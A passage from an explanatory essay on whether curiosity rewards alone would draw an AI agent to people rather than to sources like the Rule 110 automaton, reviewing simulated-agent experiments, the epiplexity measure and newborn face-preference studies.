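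It could also compute the rows in between. To find one cell ten steps ahead, it has to compute 19 cells of the next row, then 17 of the row after that, and so on down to the single target cell. The sum of the first $t$ odd numbers is $t^2$, so finding a cell $t$ steps ahead takes $t^2$ cell updates.

| Steps ahead, $t$ | Present cells that matter | Entries needed to look up the answer | Cell updates needed to work it out |
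|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 2,048 | 25 |
| 10 | 21 | 2,097,152 | 100 |
| 50 | 101 | About $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ | 2,500 |

The lookup table soon becomes too large to store, but the calculation remains easy. The agent therefore has enough facts about Rule 110, and the only thing it could still discover is how to get the answer with less work.

Gliders allow such shortcuts. They move at a steady speed, so somebody who recognises one can say where it will be in a thousand steps without filling in the thousand rows, as long as nothing hits it. Somebody who has also studied collisions can predict further. Cook needed a great deal of this knowledge for his proof. Neary's result is a strong reason to think that no shortcut works for every starting row, but Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work in which approximate predictions succeeded even for systems of this kind. A patient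 student might always be able to find more partial shortcuts.

Byrnes's worry therefore depends on whether the robot is rewarded for discovering shortcuts. Suppose it is rewarded for prediction error instead, and has to guess a cell fifty steps ahead without time to work it out. If its network is too small to learn the gliders, it will keep guessing badly and collecting reward for its mistakes, as it would in front of a noisy television. Burda and colleagues warn that unpredictability from a poor learning algorithm or an inadequate model can cause exactly the same problem as real randomness.

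Learning progress avoids this trap because a robot that has stopped improving gets no reward. The critic's reward also avoids it, because the critic estimates the error that this particular network will be left with, both from what it is too small to learn and from what is truly random. In both cases, the robot would stay with Rule 110 only as long as it kept finding shortcuts.

Information gain is harder to apply, because a programmer has to decide whether to count changes in a robot's predictions that come from calculation alone. In classical information theory, someone who knows the table and the starting row already has all the information in every later row, since those two determine the rest. Calculating a million rows would therefore produce zero information gain. Yet a real robot's predictions do change when it works out what row 1,000 looks like.

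### What a limited observer can learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to count it in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They observe that AlphaZero started from the short rules of its board games and ended up with megabytes of knowledge in its network. On the classical view, the rules already contained all of this knowledge, but nobody with an ordinary computer could have used it until AlphaZero had done the computation.

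Their measure therefore depends on how much computing time the observer has. Imagine writing a program $P$ to predict some data $X$, where the program has to run within a time limit $T$. A short program is easy to write down but may predict badly, which leaves many details of the data to be recorded separately. The best program keeps the total as small as possible:

$$\min_{P \text{ runs within } T}\Big( \underbrace{|P|}_{\text{length of the program}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(X)\big]}_{\text{what it fails to predict}} \Big).$$

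For this best program, the first part is the epiplexity of the data, which is the amount of structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The second part is the amount of information that still looks random to that observer. A row of alternating 0s and 1s has little of either. Static has a lot of randomness but almost no epiplexity, because no program helps to predict it.

Finzi and colleagues tried this on three elementary cellular automata. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells 48 steps later. The models almost immediately learned all there was to know about Rule 15, which soon repeats itself. They made no progress on Rule 30, as if it were random noise, although it is just as deterministic. On Rule 54, which produces gliders and belongs to the same class of complicated automata as Rule 110, the models improved slowly and kept improving as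 the researchers gave them more computing power.

Based on these three results, prediction error would draw an agent to Rule 30, where it would keep failing to predict what comes next, while learning progress would draw it to Rule 54. Rule 110 wasn't among the three rules, but its gliders make it likely to resemble Rule 54, so it would probably tempt an agent with a good formula more than any noisy television would.

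Epiplexity is directly related to learning progress. One way to estimate it is to take the model's error on each piece of data when it first encounters it, subtract the final model's error on the same data, and add up the differences over training. This is the same sum that Bhaskara and Wang derive for an agent's lifetime reward, provided that both measure error in bits. An agent with their ideal reward would therefore earn a total reward from a subject roughly equal to the amount of structure it can learn from that subject.

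That amount can fall as the agent becomes more powerful. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues compared two models that predicted Rule 54. One had to give the distant row directly, and the other could write out the rows in between. The direct model did better when computing power was scarce, and it learned more structure as the budget grew, presumably by learning about more kinds of glider. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think that this model had found the simple solution of applying the rule repeatedly, which needs no knowledge of gliders.

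This weakens Byrnes's example as he put it. An agent that runs Rule 110 in its head is already working through the rows in order, so it has the simple solution, and learning progress gives it no reason to continue. It would find much to learn only if it tried to predict a later row, such as row 1,000, before working out the rows in between. A mathematician might well enjoy that, but a reward for predicting one's surroundings wouldn't require it.

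### Static, Rule 110 and a talking parent

People are harder to describe with a formula than static or an automaton, but they clearly differ from both. Some of what a parent says is predictable, such as "good morning", and some is random. Much of the rest becomes predictable to someone who learns enough of the parent's words, habits and beliefs. In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) place a parent's face in a "sweet spot" between a merry-go-round, which an infant soon finds too regular, and rustling leaves, which the infant can't learn to predict.

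The table compares how long each reward would last. For Rule 110, it distinguishes an agent that predicts the next row from one that tries to predict distant rows without computing the rows in between.

| Reward | Television static | Rule 110, next row | Rule 110, distant rows | Talking parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Never ends | Ends after eight facts | Lasts as long as the agent guesses badly | Falls as the agent learns, but never to zero |
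| Count-based novelty | Never ends, since images hardly ever recur | Never ends, since new rows are always available | Never ends | Lasts as long as the parent says new things |
| Information gain | Ends once the agent knows the odds | Ends after eight facts | Zero for an ideal reasoner; lasts for a limited one while it finds shortcuts | Lasts for years |
| Learning progress | Fades, apart from a small false gain | Ends after eight facts | Lasts while the agent finds shortcuts | Lasts for years |

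Prediction error and novelty reward watching static at least as much as watching the parent, so a robot driven by either could benefit from help finding people. With information gain or learning progress, the parent scores well and static is no longer a competitor, while Rule 110 competes with the parent only in the column for distant rows.

A designer may have good reasons to combine the formulas. Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents with six kinds of intrinsic reward in many artificial environments. Information gain was usually best for finding every place and for learning how the environment worked, and novelty was best for visiting all places evenly. A combination of the two came close to the best result on every measure. But these environments had a limited number of places, so an agent could not keep finding new ones forever. A robot that can generate a new row of Rule 110 at any time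 would always have something new to look at, so including novelty in its reward would bring back the problem that information gain had solved.

### Whether Rule 110 would be a waste of time

Byrnes chose Rule 110 as an example of something that would teach an agent nothing useful, but Zhang and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. They selected elementary automata, some dull, some chaotic and some in between, and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. They then froze the inner layers of each network to preserve what it had learned, and trained only the input and output layers on new problems.

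The four new problems were unrelated to automata. Two were kinds of puzzle, one easier and one harder, in which the model had to work out how coloured shapes on a grid would change next. The others were to predict the moves of strong chess players and to find the best move in Nim, a game in which players take objects from heaps. Models trained on more complicated automata tended to do better on all four. The correlation between the automaton's complexity and the model's performance was 0.73 for the easier puzzles, 0.63 for Nim, 0.44 for chess and 0.39 for the harder puzzles.

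Complexity helped only up to a point. Some chaotic rules produced poor results, probably because the model could find no pattern in them. The order of an automaton's rows also mattered. When the researchers shuffled them, each row was as complex as before but no longer led to the next, and the models learned the easier puzzles much more slowly.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity". If they are right, that would count against Byrnes's broader claim. An agent that ignored people and studied only Rule 110 would be unable to hold a conversation, but it might be rather good at reasoning and could then learn other subjects faster. Finzi and colleagues suggest this could happen because a network that has to extract a lot of structure from one kind of data builds internal machinery, some of which it can reuse elsewhere.

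The evidence supports much less than the conjecture claims. Nearly all the models eventually reached almost perfect accuracy on the puzzles, so the benefit was mostly faster learning. On Nim, most of them got no more than 20% of the moves right. The experiment also compared automata only with one another, not with human language, so a year of listening to a parent might teach the same machinery and a language too. Finzi and colleagues stress that having a lot of structure doesn't guarantee that any of it will help with a given task. A preference for Rule 110 would still be a problem in a household robot, though perhaps a smaller one than Byrnes supposed.

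### Whether people offer more

An agent chooses among the available sources of reward, so Rule 110 keeps it from people only if Rule 110 gives it more reward than they do. The Crafter agent that relied on learning progress, for instance, still learned most of the interesting tasks even though they were mixed with many dull ones. A designer should therefore ask how fast the robot can learn from each source, as well as how long the source will last.

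Finzi and colleagues measured epiplexity, the amount of learnable structure in data, for equal amounts of web text, chess games and small photographs. Text had the most and photographs had the least. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail. Language also ranked first in estimates for much larger collections that included video. If this holds for speech, an agent rewarded for learning progress has a reason to prefer conversation to most of what its camera records, even though its reward doesn't refer to people.

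However, equal amounts of data can take different amounts of time to produce. In one second, a parent might say two words, while a robot could compute a million rows of Rule 110. Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot learns half a bit from each word and one bit about gliders from every hundred thousand rows. It would then learn one bit a second from the parent and ten from Rule 110. The parent would become the faster source once the shortcuts were so hard to find that a million rows yielded less than one bit. These figures favor Rule 110 because they leave out the time a network needs to train on the rows, which is much longer than the time needed to compute them. But they show how a private source of patterns could compete with people by producing data much faster.

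The programmer can remove much of that advantage by rewarding the household robot for predicting what it observes, a decision that has nothing to do with people. The agents in the maze and grid experiments were rewarded this way. The robot would then earn nothing for predicting rows that exist only in its memory. It could get round this by displaying the rows on a screen and watching it, as the agent in the maze did with its television. But it would have to leave the screen to look at anything else, and it could learn from the screen no faster than its camera could take in the rows.

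The comparison also depends on how much the robot has already learned. To a robot that knows no words, speech may be nearly as unpredictable as static, so a learning-progress reward would give it little reason to listen. It could learn the eight facts about Rule 110 right away, along with how kettles and doors behave. Byrnes thinks a social-attention drive matters most at this early stage, and a reward for facing a speaker could get the robot past it sooner. But gliders are also difficult for a beginner, so after the eight facts the robot would face two hard subjects, speech and gliders. A learning-progress reward would draw it to whichever it began to understand first.

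## Experiments with simulated agents

Several research groups have put curious agents in simulated rooms with other agents, without rewarding them for being sociable, and recorded what they looked at or did. Other groups have given agents a task and an expert to watch, and found that the agents often learned nothing from the expert. The results depend heavily on what else was in the room. If the only alternative to a moving companion was a blank wall, an agent's preference for the companion is weak evidence that curiosity alone would draw it to other agents in a richer setting.

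### Balls that chase and balls that drift

Kim and colleagues tested their idea about the parent's face and the rustling leaves with a robot that stands in the middle of a simulated room and can only turn. Each quarter of the room contains a few objects, such as a teddy bear or a surfboard, and one kind of behaviour, acted out by plain spheres. The robot can see at most one behaviour at a time, and because the spheres have no faces, it must rely on movement alone.

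Three of the behaviours imitate lifeless things. A static sphere never moves, a periodic one goes back and forth like a fan, and a noisy one keeps choosing new directions at random. The other four imitate living things:

- In reaching, a sphere visits the objects in its quarter one after another.
- In chasing, one sphere pursues another, which escapes when it gets too close to the edge.
- In peekaboo, a sphere hides when the robot stares at it, peeks out if the staring goes on, and returns when the robot looks away.
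- In mimicry, one sphere moves at random and a second copies its path after a delay.

The robot's reward is learning progress, and the researchers' main contribution was a practical way to calculate it. Their program keeps two copies of the world model. The new copy learns from each batch of observations, while the old copy trails behind it. After every update, the program moves the old copy's weights slightly towards those of the new one:

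$$\theta_{\text{old}} \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{reward} = \text{error}(\theta_{\text{old}}) - \text{error}(\theta_{\text{new}}).$$

With $\gamma$ set to 0.9995, the old copy is a blend of earlier models that are on average about 2,000 updates out of date. Suppose, with invented figures, that both copies have an error of 5 on the noisy sphere and 0 on the static one. The robot then gets no reward for watching either sphere. If the old copy has an error of 5 on the chase and the new copy has an error of 3, the robot gets a reward of 2 for watching the chase.

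Kim and colleagues compared this reward with four others in two rooms. The mixed room had one static, one periodic, one noisy and one animate behaviour, and the noisy room had three noisy behaviours and one animate. They repeated the comparison with eight versions of the animate behaviour, some strictly regular and some partly random. In the table, "disagreement" means that several world models learn side by side and the robot gets more reward where their predictions differ. The first two columns of numbers show how well the robot's world model predicted new cases at the end, compared with the world model of a robot that turned at random (1 means equally well).

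| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Cases with no clear preference (of 8) | Cases of fixation on noise (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress, compared with a blend of earlier models | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress, compared with the model one update earlier | 2.2 | 2.46 | 7 | 0 |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 1.25 | 0.85 | 2 | 4 |
| Disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0 | 7 |
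| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0 | 8 |

The robot with the blended reward turned to the animate spheres early and watched them more than the others, then lost interest once it could predict them. With the one-update version, the two models were usually too similar for their difference to guide the robot. *Towards Modeling the Developmental Variability of Human Attention* (2020), a shorter paper on the same work, adds that the robot with the blended reward also became indifferent when $\gamma$ was too small. So even with the right kind of curiosity, the wrong time lag can leave a robot with no interest in animate things.

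The program gave the robot the coordinates of every sphere in view instead of camera images. It also specified which spheres affected one another, so the world model used one predictor for a chaser and its target and separate predictors for unrelated spheres. Kim and colleagues had first tried a single predictor for everything, but it failed. This built-in structure treats noisy and animate spheres alike, so it isn't a social-attention drive. But it separates the things that move from their background, which an infant or a household robot would have to do for itself.

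The choice of behaviours matters more. The reward favours behaviour that is difficult but learnable, and only the animate spheres fit that description. Everything else in the room was either easy or impossible to predict. A clockwork toy with a long, complicated routine might have attracted the robot just as much.

The researchers also had small rolling robots act out the four kinds of behaviour for twelve adults, and tracked where the adults looked. The adults preferred the animate behaviours too, and divided their attention in a similar pattern. Kim and colleagues call this a pilot study, too limited for firm conclusions. Even a larger study of adults couldn't settle the dispute between Byrnes and Cannell, because adults have had decades to learn that things that chase and hide are worth watching.

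### An infant that can point

Kim and colleagues' robot could look at its companions but could affect only one of them, the peekaboo sphere. In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) simulated an infant that had two jointed arms and could move around a room. The room contained a pink ball, a green ball and a caregiver that responded to the infant.

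The caregiver stands and watches until the infant points at something. To point, the infant must face the target and hold one arm straight out for five time steps. If the infant points at the caregiver, the caregiver plays hide-and-seek by repeatedly moving behind the infant. If it points at the pink ball, the caregiver fetches the ball and rolls it to the infant, and if it points at the green ball, the caregiver throws that ball around the room. Whichever game starts first continues until the episode ends, after 200 simulated seconds.

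The researchers trained simulated infants with five curiosity rewards for 20 million steps, with three runs for each reward. None of the rewards refers to the caregiver. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which these infants, and one that acted at random, started each game.

| Reward | Hide-and-seek | Rolling the pink ball | Throwing the green ball | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
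| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Learning progress, compared with one earlier model | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Learning progress, compared with a blend of earlier models | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can come from curiosity, without a special module or a social reward. The results for three of the five rewards clearly support this. But the infants mostly got the caregiver to play by pointing at a ball. Only infants with the disagreement reward pointed at the caregiver more often than randomly moving infants did, in 38% of episodes compared with 30%. The caregiver was valuable largely because it made balls move. This resembles Cannell's account, in which a parent first matters as a means of getting things done, although these infants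 were curious and had no reward for influence.

This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in Kim and colleagues' rooms. The blended version of learning progress did best in those rooms, but the infant using it started games less than half as often as one moving at random. Disagreement and the random-network reward worked best for the infant, although agents using them had often fixated on noise in the rooms.

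Two differences between the worlds could explain this. Doyle and colleagues' room has no sphere that drifts at random, so a reward that draws the infant to noise does little harm. And the caregiver does nothing interesting until the infant holds a particular pose for five steps. A reward for recent improvement gives the infant no reason to try a pose with an unknown result, whereas a reward for novelty does. The researchers ran each reward only three times, so learning progress might also have failed partly because of how they set it up.

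If the explanation is right, an agent rewarded for learning progress may be slow to discover that another agent responds to it. Rewarding novelty would lead to this discovery sooner, but the agent would never lose interest in new rows of Rule 110. A designer could reward learning progress and add a small reward for facing the caregiver until the first few games have taken place, which would be Byrnes's drive limited to early training.

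Even in this quiet room, the infant rewarded for prediction error became distracted. Once the caregiver had rolled the pink ball over, the infant spent most of its time knocking it back and forth between its own arms. The world model never learned to predict these collisions well, so they kept producing reward. The infant needed the caregiver to deliver the ball but had little need for the caregiver after that.

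In a second experiment, which used the disagreement reward, Doyle and colleagues varied the caregiver's availability from 1% to 99% of episodes. Infants with an unresponsive caregiver mainly explored the movements of their own bodies. Those with a responsive caregiver became much better at predicting difficult scenes with balls and the caregiver. They were only slightly worse at predicting balls and the caregiver in scenes from infants whose caregivers rarely responded.

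The same curiosity led the simulated infant to explore either its own arms or the outside world, depending on whether the caregiver responded. This supports Cannell's emphasis on an infant's surroundings. It also shows how little the infant needed a person, since the caregiver is a short program that reacts to pointing. A ball-throwing machine that reacted in the same way would presumably have worked as well.

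### A curious viewer of situation comedies

In *Deep Curiosity Loops in Social Environments*, Barkan and Gordon (2018) ran an experiment with footage of real people, taken from ten seasons of *The Big Bang Theory*. Their agent can't talk to the characters or change what they do. It looks at a small patch of the picture and can move the patch up, down, left or right, or leave it where it is.

The researchers cut the programme into 7,855 short shots, totalling 203,780 frames at five frames a second. They left out shots with much camera movement and material with captions or subtitles. One network predicted each new frame, and the agent's reward was the size of the network's errors. This network was very simple and learned only to predict that the next frame would look like the present one. Its errors therefore showed where something had moved, so the curiosity reward led the agent to look for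 movement.

In a sitcom, movement mostly comes from people. Barkan and Gordon used a standard face-detection program to locate faces in about 100,000 pairs of successive frames. In all but three pairs, the picture changed more inside the face regions than outside them.

A second network learned to estimate how much reward each part of the picture would lead to. Its input was a single still frame, so it had to learn what things that tend to move look like. It learned to give high values to faces and hands, even though nobody had labelled them.

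The researchers then treated these values as a face detector and tested them on later seasons. On a standard scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.877. With the best cut-off they found, it marked 86% of what the ordinary face-detection program counted as face and wrongly marked 18% of the rest. Some of those mistakes were hands, which are also useful to look at when learning about people.

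Barkan and Gordon's result shows that a crude reward can produce a face detector through learning, given the right things to watch. This doesn't contradict Byrnes's argument for an innate face detector. An innate detector would still have the advantage of working on the first day, whereas the learned one needed eight seasons of television.

This result depends mostly on what the agent watched. When the camera is still and the captions are gone, little moves in a sitcom except the actors and whatever they are holding. An electric fan behind the sofa would have given the agent a steady reward, and a television showing static would have given it a larger one. Barkan and Gordon planned to try other programmes next, including National Geographic's, to see which features the same agent would pick out. From those, it would probably learn about animals, and perhaps waterfalls.

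Gordon (2019), in *Social behaviour as an emergent property of embodied curiosity*, argues that social behaviour can emerge in a robot that has a drive to learn as much as possible and is in a human-like environment. Researchers have used similar algorithms to explain how rodents move their whiskers and the order in which infants learn speech sounds. Barkan and Gordon note that these studies differ mostly in the agent's environment.

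These results are good evidence for a flexible kind of curiosity, and they make a built-in drive to pay attention to people look less necessary in a family home. But Byrnes could accept them all and still want the drive for a machine if nobody had chosen its surroundings with people in mind.

### Newborns that stop learning

Lee, Wood and Wood (2021), in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, asked whether curiosity could make young animals stay together. They put ten simulated chicks in a white chamber, each with its own randomly initialised network and a camera on its head. Each chick received a reward for errors in predicting features that help to identify its own actions, and a small penalty for moving.

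To measure grouping, the researchers took the average distance from each chick to its nearest neighbour and divided it by the distance expected if the chicks were scattered at random. A result near 0 means the chicks are huddled together, 1 means they are scattered at random, and anything higher means they keep apart. After 1,000 training episodes, the chicks scored 0.22, compared with 0.85 for chicks that moved at random.

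The researchers then moved the experiment to a fenced field with grass, trees and mountains, and added a comparison that the other studies lack. They raised some chicks together and others alone, with the same networks and reward, then tested each set in a group.

| Chicks in the field | Grouping score |
|---|---|
| Raised together | 0.40 |
| Moving at random | 0.96 |
| Raised alone | 1.19 |

The chicks raised alone largely ignored one another. An innate preference for company should have appeared in both sets, so the chicks raised together had learned theirs. They showed the same preference with other network sizes and camera resolutions, but the grouping disappeared when the researchers cut the curiosity reward to a tenth of its usual strength.

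A simulated chick that is rewarded for what it can't predict ought to lose interest in its companions as it gets to know them. Lee and colleagues avoided this by reducing the learning rate to zero over the course of training and freezing every network before the test. A frozen chick still approaches whatever used to surprise it, even if it would no longer find it surprising. The researchers say that if learning stayed on, the chicks would continue to look for unpredictable experiences. They compare the cut-off to the sensitive period in young birds, when a chick forms an attachment to the animals around it.

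This gives some support to the idea that a drive needed only in early training could leave a lasting interest. Here the early reward wasn't even social. But an agent that can no longer learn is of little use as a household robot. A designer might freeze only the network that chooses where to go and let the world model keep learning, which Lee and colleagues didn't try. The designer would also have to choose when to freeze it. Early in training the chicks spread out to explore before they began to group, so a freeze at that stage would have preserved a habit of keeping apart.

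In another experiment, the researchers raised single simulated chicks with one object that moved at random. When later given a choice, each chick spent more time with that object than with one of a different colour or shape. This closely resembles imprinting in real chicks. It is also an attachment to noise, because the object's path contained nothing to learn except that it was random. The chicks' reward was prediction error, and the only moving thing in the chamber produced it whether or not it behaved like an animal.

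Lee and colleagues expected the simulated chicks to group because the other chicks were the least predictable things around. The white chamber otherwise contained only walls, and the field added only scenery. The chicks might also have gathered around an unpredictable object, such as a tree moving in a strong wind.

Flocks have also emerged from a general motive other than curiosity. Lee and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents on a flat plane tried to maximise the number of different views they could expect to reach. This goal is close to Cannell's empowerment. The agents stayed together and moved in the same direction, but their world was much simpler and they didn't have to recognise one another from images.

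A more recent study, *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, compares real fish with curious artificial fish in virtual tanks. The artificial fish learned to group, and turned towards one another more strongly as they developed, as real fish do. When the researchers raised them in surroundings that matched those of an experiment on real fish, they also came to prefer members of their own group to outsiders. A general reward doesn't specify which group a fish belongs to, so experience must have determined both whether it wanted company and whose company it preferred.

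### Watching somebody open a door

An agent can watch others for a long time without getting better at anything. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2020) explains how this happens, using the example of a novice agent that has to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. The novice is rewarded only when it reaches the goal. An expert in the same room knows what to do, and the novice sees it open the door.

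The novice learns by a common method that makes actions more likely if reward followed them. Over an episode, the change to its behaviour is

$$\text{change} \;\propto\; \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t,$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action it took in the situation it was in, the gradient $\nabla$ is the adjustment that would make that action more likely, and $R_t$ is the reward that came afterwards. If the novice never reaches the goal, every $R_t$ is zero, so the whole sum is zero. The episode in which it saw the door open leaves its network exactly as it was.

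A second common method, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, does little better. As the novice keeps failing, all its estimates fall to zero. The correct estimate for an open door is also zero, so the network can then produce it without representing the door.

Ndousse and colleagues found that agents trained in these standard ways failed to learn from experts in most circumstances. To address this, they also trained the same network to predict the next image, adjusting it to reduce its average error. When the expert opens a door, the image changes, so the network can learn from the demonstration even if the episode ends without reward. Predicting the next image also requires predicting what the expert will do.

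The added prediction task covers walls and keys as much as experts, and the network receives no information about which parts of the image are other agents, so the task is not a social-attention drive. It isn't a curiosity reward either, because it changes what the network learns from an image without rewarding the agent for going to see it. It most resembles Cannell's account of how an infant learns to model speech by predicting everything it hears.

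Prediction alone wasn't enough, so the researchers also designed a world, called Goal Cycle, where agents have to visit several identical-looking tiles in a hidden order. Agents lose points for each mistake, so they do much better by watching an expert that already knows the order than by working it out alone. The researchers also gave agents visible signs of how well others were doing, since people and animals prefer to copy those who seem successful. To keep novices from depending on experts, the researchers alternated between training them with experts and training them alone.

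Under these conditions, the novices learned skills that agents trained alone didn't discover, and some eventually did better than the experts. They could also take cues from new experts in an unfamiliar world. Agents trained to copy recorded demonstrations didn't adapt in this way. The novices didn't have to copy anyone, and they could learn not to follow an agent if doing so brought little reward.

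The researchers contrast this with earlier work in which novices benefited from an expert only when the expert used information the novices couldn't see. Their own experts were more skilled but had no private information.

### Noticing people and learning from them

Suppose the household robot needs its charger, which is in a locked cupboard, and a person takes a key from a hook and opens the cupboard. To benefit from this, the robot must have its camera pointed at the person, and it must update its world model to include the fact that this key opens that cupboard. Later, it needs a reason to fetch the key, which the reward for charging can supply.

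The studies of curiosity deal mainly with the first two steps. Kim and colleagues' robot looked at animate spheres and learned to predict them, but it could only turn, so it could not use what it learned. They say the next problem is to get an observer to learn from others how to do things itself. Ndousse and colleagues' novices had plenty of uses for what the experts knew, but at first they had no way to learn from seeing something that brought no reward.

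The two kinds of study seem to disagree about whether agents need something extra because their agents are rewarded differently. A curious agent earns its reward from predictions, so a surprising door affects its learning at once. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal needs another source for that effect, such as a prediction task. With that task, it can learn from an expert without any special interest in experts, if the expert is in view and worth following.

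A social-attention drive alone helps only with the first step. If a programmer gave the original novice a point for every face in view, its rewards would no longer be zero, but it would learn to keep faces in view and still have little reason to represent the lock. Byrnes would build in curiosity alongside the drive, and these results suggest he would need to. They also fit his example of Ahmed and the ice cream, since the novices used the experts' knowledge only because they sought the same kind of reward.

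A stricter test of learning is whether the agent can still do the task after its guide leaves, since an agent that had only learned to stay close to people would then fail. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Cultural General Intelligence Team, 2022) describes such a test at DeepMind. In one example, the agent enters a landscape it hasn't seen in training, finds a character controlled by a human, and follows it past obstacles to a series of goals that earn points. The human then leaves, and the agent repeats the route from memory.

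The team trained the agent without any recorded human data, yet the agent could learn from a human it had just met. This weakens the idea that an AI can get information about people only from their writing or recordings. But the person was leading the agent to points, so the result doesn't show that it would take an interest in people whatever they were doing. An agent that meets only unhelpful people would not have this reason to follow them.

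Programmers can also reward an agent directly for influencing other agents, as in some of the work that Cannell cites. But they then have to specify who the other agents are, so this kind of reward is closer to a social-attention drive than to the general empowerment that Cannell thinks will make such a drive unnecessary.

### The experiment with a real competitor

Few researchers have studied artificial curiosity in social settings. *Expressive Cognitive Architecture for a Curious Social Robot* notes that most work on artificial curiosity focuses on a game or on the robot itself. The few studies that include companions leave out what worries Byrnes, a lifeless subject that an agent can keep learning about indefinitely. In these studies, the companions competed for the agent's attention with scenery, balls, regular movements and noise, none of which resembled the distant rows of the cellular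 automaton Rule 110.

A researcher could replace the periodic sphere in Kim and colleagues' room with a strip of lamps that shows successive rows of Rule 110, starting from a new random row every few minutes. A robot rewarded for progress in predicting the next row should learn the eight entries of the rule's table and then turn back to the animate spheres. If it had to predict fifty rows ahead, it might keep watching the lamps, particularly once the spheres had become predictable.

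That would not be a fair comparison, however, because the spheres are much simpler than people. The robot mastered their short programs, but a person keeps saying and doing new things that depend on what happened earlier. The experiment would need a companion with similarly complex behavior. Otherwise, it would only show that Rule 110 is more interesting than a simple routine such as peekaboo.

Lamps also leave out an important part of Byrnes's example, since his agent runs Rule 110 in its head. A programmer could give Doyle and colleagues' infant a similar option by adding a fourteenth action that, each time the infant chose it, showed the next row of an automaton nobody else could see. The infant that knocked a ball between its arms already did something comparable, because it had found a source of surprises that it could operate without help. Across its training, it pointed at the caregiver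 in only 7% of episodes, compared with 30% for an infant that moved at random.

None of the curiosity studies trained an otherwise identical agent with a reward for facing its companions, so we can't tell how much time a social-attention drive would have saved, even in the rooms where curiosity alone succeeded. A full test would compare four groups of agents, with and without the drive and with and without the automaton.

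## What newborns attend to before they have learned much

None of the simulated agents began with a preference for faces. Human newborns may have one, and Byrnes relies on evidence about newborns when he argues that an AI would need something similar. But babies start learning at once, so a two-day-old who prefers faces might have been born with the preference or picked it up from two days of seeing mostly faces. Researchers have therefore tested babies within minutes of birth, fetuses in the womb, and animals raised without seeing a face.

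### The first hour

In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975) tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. They slowly moved four patterns across each baby's view: a drawing of a face, two versions with the features scrambled, and a blank head shape. The babies turned their eyes and heads farther to follow the face than the other patterns. The delivery staff and experimenters had worn partial face masks, so the babies had hardly seen a face, though the masks presumably left the eyes uncovered.

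Psychologists largely ignored this result for more than a decade, partly because other studies had found no preference for faces in one-month-olds. Johnson, Dziurawiec and colleagues then repeated the experiment with tighter controls in *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* (1991). The 24 babies, on average 37 minutes old, each lay on an experimenter's lap inside the arc of a large protractor. The experimenter held a white, head-shaped board about 20 centimetres from the baby's face and moved it sideways at five degrees a second. She had shuffled the boards and could see only their unmarked backs, so she didn't know which pattern the baby was following.

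The babies' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face for 40 and the blank board for 21. Adding features to the blank board therefore increased tracking by 19 degrees, and arranging them as a face increased it by another 8. Much of a newborn's interest in a drawn face is interest in patterns of any kind.

A second experiment, with 41 babies at another hospital, tested which aspects of the face mattered. This time the patterns were a detailed face, a face with its features in the wrong places, three dark squares in the positions of the eyes and mouth, and the same three squares upside down. The babies followed the detailed face farther than the misplaced features or the upside-down squares. But the result for the upright squares didn't differ significantly from the result for either the detailed face or the upside-down squares, so the experiment didn't settle whether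 three squares in the right places are enough to make babies follow a pattern farther.

A baby can see a face many times in its first hour, so very fast learning could still explain the preference. If so, older babies should prefer faces more strongly. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, checked this by comparing babies of different ages. Among the 41 babies, the preference was slightly weaker in the older ones (a correlation of −0.20, which could easily be chance). In a later group of 20 babies, tested on their second day, the correlation was −0.50. Both groups were small, but neither showed any sign of learning.

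### An early mechanism and a later one

Morton and Johnson suspected that one-month-olds seemed to have lost the preference because of how researchers had tested them. In most of the earlier studies, babies looked straight at a stationary pattern until they lost interest, whereas the newborns had to keep turning to hold a moving pattern in view.

They and their colleagues gave both tests to older babies. For the turning test, a baby sat on an adult's lap in a chair that slowly rotated away from a screen.

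| Age | Turning to keep a pattern in view | Looking straight at a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | Babies follow the face farthest | No preference |
| 10 weeks | No preference | Babies watch the face longest |
| 19 weeks | No preference | Babies watch the face least |

The youngest group's preference for the face came mainly from babies under about 30 days old. By 19 weeks, the babies had probably seen enough faces to find a motionless drawing dull, since they preferred the face again when the researchers made its features move.

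A single mechanism that faded and recovered would have produced the same ups and downs in both tests. If the turning test were just more sensitive, it would have picked up the preference at ten weeks too. Morton and Johnson concluded that there are two mechanisms, and named the first CONSPEC, after "conspecific". It makes a newborn turn towards anything at the edge of its vision that has roughly the layout of a face, even three dark blobs. CONSPEC only has to pick out a parent's face from the other things a newborn usually sees, so it doesn't have to recognise human beings.

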